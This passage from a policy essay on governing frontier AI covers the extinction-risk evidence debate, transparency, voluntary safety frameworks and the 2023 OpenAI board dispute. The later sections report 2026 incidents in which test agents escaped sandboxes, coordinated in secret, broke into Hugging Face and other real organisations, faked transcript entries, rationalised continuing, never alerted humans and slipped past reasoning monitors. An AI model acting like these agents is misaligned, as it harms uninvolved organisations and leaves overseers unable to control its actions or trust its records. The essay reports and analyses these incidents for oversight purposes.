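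If Higgins is right that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents, the hype objection supports Toner's conclusion. Governments inspect restaurants because owners can be careless, and they can oversee AI companies for the same reason without believing that AI systems intend harm.

### Whether the evidence is too speculative

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that nobody has comparable records or a precise model for AI catastrophe. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction therefore range from Dalrymple's 5–8% to MIRI's more than 90%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. A government that used these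 figures in a cost-benefit analysis could justify almost any policy by choosing which expert's estimate to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on political philosophy, arguing that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to licensing or halting AI research, since those policies would restrict everyone, including people who think the danger is imaginary.

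Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued on more practical grounds that governments and researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. It accepted that superintelligence would be extremely risky if nobody had solved alignment, but said that its arrival was remote. To support this, it claimed that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

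The argument that there was plenty of time assumed that AI was far from speeding up AI research, and that assumption has held up badly. Six weeks before the argument was made, Toner had cited Google's use of its Gemini model to speed up the training of AI models by 1%, which saved the company millions of dollars. She also listed reasons why such gains might stay small, including bugs and AI's poor research judgement. By January 2026, a CSET workshop report had found that leading companies were using their own systems to accelerate research.

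The commentary also treated a modest improvement in one OpenAI model as a sign that progress was slowing. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share some of its scepticism, warned two months later that people who change their view of AI's future because of a single product release probably had weak evidence to begin with. Brookings returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Is the AI existential threat real*, a collection by scholars from across the institution on the risks and what regulation was needed.

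Others were still objecting to the evidence that autumn. Cooper reports reading the AI safety literature as an outsider and finding mostly imaginary scenarios, vague definitions and predictions that nobody could attach realistic probabilities to. Cooper is especially frustrated that when an AI solves a hard mathematics problem, people treat every frightening prediction as more likely. That complaint is partly fair, because success in mathematics shows that AI is becoming more capable but is little evidence of whether an AI would resist its operators.

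Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, from October 2026, emphasises that beliefs about AI-driven extinction are much older than the large language models people now worry about. This is a reason to ask whether believers are fitting new facts to an old story. It can also count in their favour, because a prediction made before the evidence arrived tests a theory better than an explanation made up afterwards. The article accepts that some people are good at anticipating what is coming, as physicists were when they realised early what relativity made possible. How much credit the older theorists deserve depends on how specific they were. Their prediction that AI systems would cheat to reach their goals was useful, but the prediction that AI will turn the planet into paperclips has not yet told anyone much.

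Irving's title is a reply to people who want to wait for better evidence. Decisive evidence might arrive too late to use, but that reasoning alone could justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. Governments need some evidence before they act, and how much they need should depend on how burdensome the action is.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Nobody proposed evacuating cities, but astronomers kept tracking the asteroid until they could rule out a collision. With frontier models, companies own much of the equipment needed for research into their risks. Outsiders can study a released model, but they can't see what an unreleased one is doing unless its owner lets them.

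So the lack of evidence is a good argument against a halt but a poor one against making companies disclose more. It would also be a much weaker argument against stronger measures if researchers found that misaligned behaviour became harder to train away as models became more capable, including when the models didn't detect that they were being tested. Researchers would need access to the companies' most advanced systems to find out whether this happens.

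### Transparency and open models

Arnold and Toner had already proposed an alliance on this basis in 2024, without asking either camp to change its mind about extinction. They wanted more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure risk, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure rules for high-stakes AI, and clear liability. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that transparency helps whichever view of AI is correct, and they also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

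| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals which products hurt people, and how often | Reveals near misses, if the rules cover them |
| Independent audits | Can find errors and bias in a hiring system | Can check how a company contains unreleased agents |
| Liability | Compensates people whom a product harms | Gives companies a reason to restrict their agents, but may come too late for a lasting loss of control |
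| Open release of the most capable models | Keeps a few companies from controlling the technology | Makes a dangerous model impossible to recall |

Incident reporting is the best example of a rule that can serve both camps. Volunteers compile many of the public records of AI incidents from news stories, so those records omit incidents that journalists didn't hear about. Arnold and Toner want a government-backed system with powers to investigate, like those in aviation. The same system could record both a benefits office wrongly cutting off payments and an AI agent getting out of a laboratory's test.

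Incident reporting would have to cover both present harms and loss of control. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the reach of this duty depends on how that term is defined. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that escaped from a test and did no damage might not qualify, even though people worried about loss of control would want to know about it. LawAI recommends a broader reading based on the law's purpose. An explicit requirement to report near misses would be clearer, and would take nothing away from people who care about present harms.

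The two camps also want companies to disclose different things. Someone investigating discrimination may care most about a company's training data, while Toner would want to know what its unreleased agents can access. A regulator with a small staff would have to choose which to examine first, so how far the two camps can agree on disclosure depends partly on the regulator's funding.

Disclosure rules can't settle the conflict over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available, because they fear concentrated power and want defenders to have good tools. They accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed, and call the tension "inescapable". Advocates of a halt would restrict such models, and Toner would delay the release of the most capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments cautiously promote openness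 for now and be ready to change course. That would work for most policies, but a government couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

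## Whether AI companies can govern themselves

AI companies still make most of the decisions about their unreleased models, including whether one is too dangerous to train or use. Many of their leaders share Toner's worries about steering AI systems and about competition. They think the world is safer if careful developers lead, following rules they set for themselves, than if those developers stop and others carry on.

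### The developers' case

Safety researchers need capable models to study. Older chatbots, for example, rarely noticed when they were being tested, so researchers who had only those chatbots could learn little about models that do. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

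Capable models also speed up alignment research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a commenter who was shocked by how much AI agents had helped the best alignment researchers. But the commenter took this as a reason to slow down, because an extra six months would now allow far more safety work than it would have before.

A leading company can also set an example. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks then served as a foundation for rules on frontier AI in California, New York and the EU.

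Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a third argument in September 2026, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Pachocki said his best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. The models could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

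Every company can argue that it needs to build powerful AI for defence, but each model built for defence is another danger for everyone else to defend against. Defenders also don't always need more capable AI. When Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws, it found them much faster than people could patch them.

The argument for staying at the front of AI development depends on how much a careful company changes the others. Suppose that two careless developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 2% chance. With all three at work, the chance of a catastrophe is 11.6%. If the careful company stops, the chance falls to 9.8%. Staying makes the world safer only if the company's research, example and lobbying cut each rival's risk from 5% to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company can be safer than its rivals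 and still raise the total risk. A careful company that competes hard may also make its rivals hurry.

### How a voluntary safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangers that its models may not pose yet. Anthropic built its 2023 policy out of "if-then" commitments, which worked roughly like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people to make biological weapons.
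2. It tests its models to find out how close they are to having that ability.
3. If a model has the ability, the company introduces a stricter set of safeguards.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops training or releasing more powerful models until they are.

Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, automatic filters that check users' requests and a model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its voluntary policy led it to develop better filters than it otherwise would have, which is decent evidence that voluntary rules can change what a company does.

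The fourth step matters most, because a company that takes it could lose its lead. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI similarly promised to halt development at a "critical" level of risk.

The company also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides when to rewrite the rules. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that several outside experts thought the models that broke into Hugging Face might have reached OpenAI's critical level. In late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. It had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and barred its researchers from using it, which was sensible. But nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had applied its own rule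 or just done what seemed prudent at the time.

### Toner and McCauley's objection

Toner had argued two years earlier that such rules would give way under commercial pressure. She made the case with Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had served on OpenAI's board with her. In their *Economist* article, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start building effective regulation immediately.

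Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had joined OpenAI's board cautiously optimistic. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity". It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge and had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors. Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI.

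### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; McCauley; and Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner announced that they had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had made it harder to do their job and that they no longer had confidence in him. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

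Staff and investors wanted to know what Altman had concealed, but the directors gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever was among them, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

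Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, and he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She said that after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. In October 2023, two executives had told the directors about their bad experiences with him. In her view, Altman could explain away any single incident, but the pattern left the directors unable to trust what he told them.

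In another podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (February 2025), Toner said many people had bad things to say about a powerful person but wouldn't speak up while they expected that person to stay in power. She also said the popular story that the dispute was about "safety versus progress" had no connection to reality.

Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist*. The new board had commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review found that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also ruled out, as reasons for the dismissal, worries about how fast OpenAI was moving, its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and partners. Taylor and Summers said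 Altman had been "highly forthcoming" during their six months of almost daily contact with the company. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Business Insider quoted them as saying the board was taking "commensurate steps to ensure safety and security".

Very little of this contradicts Toner. She had accused Altman of misleading the directors, and that isn't among the concerns the review ruled out. His openness with a new board is also weak evidence about how he treated the old one. In a 2025 deposition for a lawsuit Musk brought, Sutskever said that before the dismissal he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

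But the reviewers saw far more evidence than the public has. According to OpenAI's summary, they concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted within their discretion. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the reviewers weighed the evidence on Altman's honesty.

### How much the dispute proves

Toner and the reviewers agree that the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous product, so the dispute can't show that the desire for profit overrode a safety decision. It gives better evidence on two narrower points.

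Directors can't judge whether a company is being careful if they don't trust its chief executive and he controls what they know. A legal right to dismiss him gives them little power if the staff can move to an investor's company within a week. OpenAI's staff were prepared to do so partly because of money. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and those shares might have become nearly worthless if the company had collapsed. But many were also loyal to Altman, and the directors made things worse by refusing to explain themselves. With a convincing explanation, they might have kept enough of the staff to survive.

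The claim that OpenAI was the most promising candidate for self-governance is also doubtful. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a different structure, in which trustees with no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors. The failure of OpenAI's structure doesn't show that every other structure will fail.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It broke up the team ten months later, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Companies have also changed course together. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute points to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google working with the military, which some AI companies once broadly prohibited.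 That change shows how easily companies can drop a rule, though some people would defend the new policy on its merits.

Toner told Clearer Thinking that the more people who have to agree to a decision, the more obvious the problem has to be. This may be a better argument than the one about profit. A company may see signs of danger that justify stopping but aren't clear enough to persuade its investors, staff and customers. Anthropic has since run into a version of this difficulty. It reports a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests can't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

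### Costly signals

People outside a company need some way to tell serious promises from empty ones. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the paper that Altman disliked, is about this problem. In this CSET brief, Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels borrow the idea of costly signals from the study of international relations. A costly signal is a statement or action that will damage the sender's finances, reputation or political standing if they fail to follow through.

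The consequences of breaking a pledge matter because careless companies can make pledges too. Suppose half of AI companies are careful, and 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones would publish a pledge to pause. Seeing the pledge should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is careful from 50% to only 53%. If the consequences of breaking the pledge were so severe that only 20% of careless companies would risk making it, the estimate should rise to 82%.

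Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds of cost:

| Kind | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public promise | A commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, and repeatedly | Continued verification of how a data centre uses its chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Research on models that are easier to interpret |

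Their example of installment costs was Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until another company had released something similar. They thought this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Altman understandably objected to a member of his own board writing this about a competitor. But Anthropic had given up a chance to be first, which a company interested only in sales probably wouldn't have done.

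### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind was an example of tying hands. The company withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its policy. Semafor reports that one board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

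One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Another was that the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Anthropic also said that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND, for example, has described security meant to withstand the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

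The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company sets itself public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and one other official approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trustees must also approve the report.

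Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model also has strong safety measures, and Anthropic needs time to match those measures. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, the situation that worries Toner most.

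The old pledge was a weak costly signal because Anthropic could change it whenever its board agreed, and the penalty for doing so was mostly bad publicity. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Investors were less troubled. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. At that valuation, a pause that cut the company's value by even 2% would cost its shareholders $30 billion, far more than any likely cost of the bad publicity.

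Still, the pledge had some force. Anthropic said that no rival had yet forced the choice on it, so it could have left the promise in place and looked better. Changing the text suggests that people inside the company expected to be held to it. The risk reports may prove more informative than the pledge, because each one could embarrass the company. Anthropic's general stance on safety may also hurt the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned of a possible "political backlash" against that stance in the filing for its share sale. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

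The day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Nobel laureates, advocates of a halt, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the centre accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

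The second charge is true, although the signers' claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair as a description of the February change, which the company announced and explained at length. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to soften a safety bill, got some of the changes it wanted, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It supported a lighter bill the following year.

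The first charge depends on whether having a careful company in the lead makes the others safer, and the signers don't agree on the answer. Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster development, presumably objects to Anthropic for different reasons than Nate Soares, who wants everyone to stop.

Anthropic also concedes a point to Toner in its policy. It writes that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. So a company that has tried harder than most to govern itself no longer thinks self-governance will be enough for the most capable systems.

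### Companies ask for help

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would be used to slow AI research if AI systems started doing most of it and progress became too fast to understand or control. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

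By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki signed, along with senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Thezvi quotes a count, made soon after publication, in which signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signers are therefore a small minority of employees, though an unusually senior one.

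The letter is weak evidence of what the companies will do, because signing it committed nobody to anything. A company can endorse it and train its next model the same day. Some signers apparently still expected signing to have bad consequences for them, since almost a quarter of the first 1,134 withheld their names. Soares thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it and wouldn't let its engineers begin by saying that it could lead to better commutes.

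The letter is much better evidence of what the signers believe. People who run AI companies have a strong incentive to tell the public that they can manage the risks themselves, but these signers said competition prevents them from slowing down without help. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, had similar worries about competition. Some signers wanted something close to Toner's proposals. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said governments should start by requiring more transparency about training and internal deployment, because the public can't make democratic decisions about AI without that information.

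Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The letter suggests an easier problem. If the signers are right about their employers, each company would slow down as long as it could be sure its rivals were doing the same, and reliable inspections might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would try to overtake rivals that slowed down, so governments would also need to impose penalties. A true prisoner's dilemma is hard to rule out given the money involved, since Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

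Companies could give better evidence of their intentions by agreeing now to let inspectors see their largest training runs, before any slowdown begins. Inspections would be a small burden for a company that meant to keep its word, but a much larger one for a company that planned to race ahead in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step in that direction in autumn 2026 by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

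## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into the computers of uninvolved organisations during tests of how dangerous the models were. Most of the public information about the break-ins comes from the two companies. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

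### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and instructions to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. Both models still had some safety training, because neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to go along with any request.

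OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all fetch packages from one internal server.

Many of the tasks were also broken. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. This was unintentional, as it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. An agent given several days to work on an impossible task had little left to try except cheating.

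### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. By the next day, some had found a flaw in the package server that let them reach the internet, and some had found a way to leave messages for each other there. More than 50 agents were using what became the main message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 eventually used it, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

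The agents on the board soon developed something like management. One agent with an impossible task passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients divided up many of them and passed them on. Agents that were nearly out of budget came under pressure to run experiments that would ruin their own scores but give the others useful information, and several agreed.

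Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores on the first evening. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected.

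That search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were more interested in how the scoring worked than in the answers, although many early accounts described the hack as a theft of answers and OpenAI's own report still does. Of 100 agents examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer as a reason, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them.

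On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords that their owners had accidentally made public. On 11 July the agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal secret information and then to run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator powers over several parts. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of source code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face also found the agents had reached five customer datasets.

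Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Who noticed, and when

Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), is fair, and the earliest signs appeared about two months before the attack.

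| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an OpenAI team sees agents using the notes and going online without permission |
| 26 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test gain administrator powers over the server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that it needn't be stopped |
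| 5 July | After the server crashes, staff discover the takeover and disconnect it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same attack |
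| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, but only as a worried customer.

Soon after the disclosure, The Record wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's later account suggests it probably would have. The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff who followed it up found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, but the attack had been over for a week by then.

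OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after it knew what to look for. An alert also isn't enough. Staff correctly traced the alert on 27 June to the test, but they let the test continue. On 5 July the people in charge of the response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating, even though another team had seen them do it in May.

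### Why the figures differ

Press accounts differ on dates and numbers, mostly because reporters counted different things. Fortune (2026) dated the hack to early July, which fits the agents' first access to the internet better than the break-in. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 agents with an earlier belief that there had been one or two. That belief probably came from confusing agents with models, since two models powered all the agents. The newspaper's "six-day period" matches 8 to 13 July, when the message board was active, while the break-in took three days.

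| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2 | Models involved, with the research model powering about 95% of the agents |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board |
| About 1,300 | Transcripts the investigators studied, from two overlapping sets |
| About 17,600 | Agent actions that Hugging Face recovered for 9–13 July |
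| More than 70,000 | Messages and files on the board |

The investigators found that more than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for several hours before the attack joined in. This figure doesn't show how likely agents in general are to attack a stranger's servers, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

### What the agents wrote to themselves

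Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. Agents often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns rarely had an effect, though one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered the plan manipulative.

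No agent tried to tell a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, and one of their reasons for not doing so was that reporting wasn't part of the task.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. That is hard to reconcile with what Wijk and colleagues found, which was that about 7% of the transcripts they were given contained at least one false entry showing a result the agent had made up. The false entries they found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparation for them was still visible in the transcripts. But the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones, and a company that relies on these records should worry that agents learned to alter them at all.

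The agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents meant to deceive people. In the worst instance, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, which ended on 13 July, so they didn't study the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself. The company could remove any non-public information from what they published, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. They also admit to thinking about whether a harsh report would discourage other companies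 from inviting investigators.

They couldn't run the research model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had restricted access to it, so they couldn't test whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. That question was also outside their remit, as was how the behaviour arose in training.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to point out that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

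The basic facts are still secure, because the messages survive and the three organisations that examined the attack agree on its course. The findings about motives and concealment are less certain, and the errors may well make the agents look better than they were.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs, six of which led to attacks on real organisations. In every case the model was looking for a flag in an exercise built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercise left the internet available.

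- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Four of the six runs attacked this company.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
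- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

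In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident, which it dated to April, had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The gap is about seven months if counted from the January case.

Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

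### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic thought its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. According to MINT, a digest of AI research, the writer Tim Hua objected on the forum LessWrong the same day, arguing that all three models had rationalised what they did.

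Anthropic came to accept much of this view. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company blames poor security and two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Anthropic later tested this by changing the evidence and rerunning the models from different points in the incidents. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same computer outputs without the rest of the context. This is good evidence that the model said it believed it was in a simulation at least partly because it had a task to finish. Opus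 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In most of the reruns, the research model carried on attacking. Its decision to stop in the original run had been the most encouraging part of the July account, and Anthropic had taken comfort from it.

Anthropic tested several monitoring systems on the old transcripts. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led that monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody had been harmed.

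### What training on flawed tasks does

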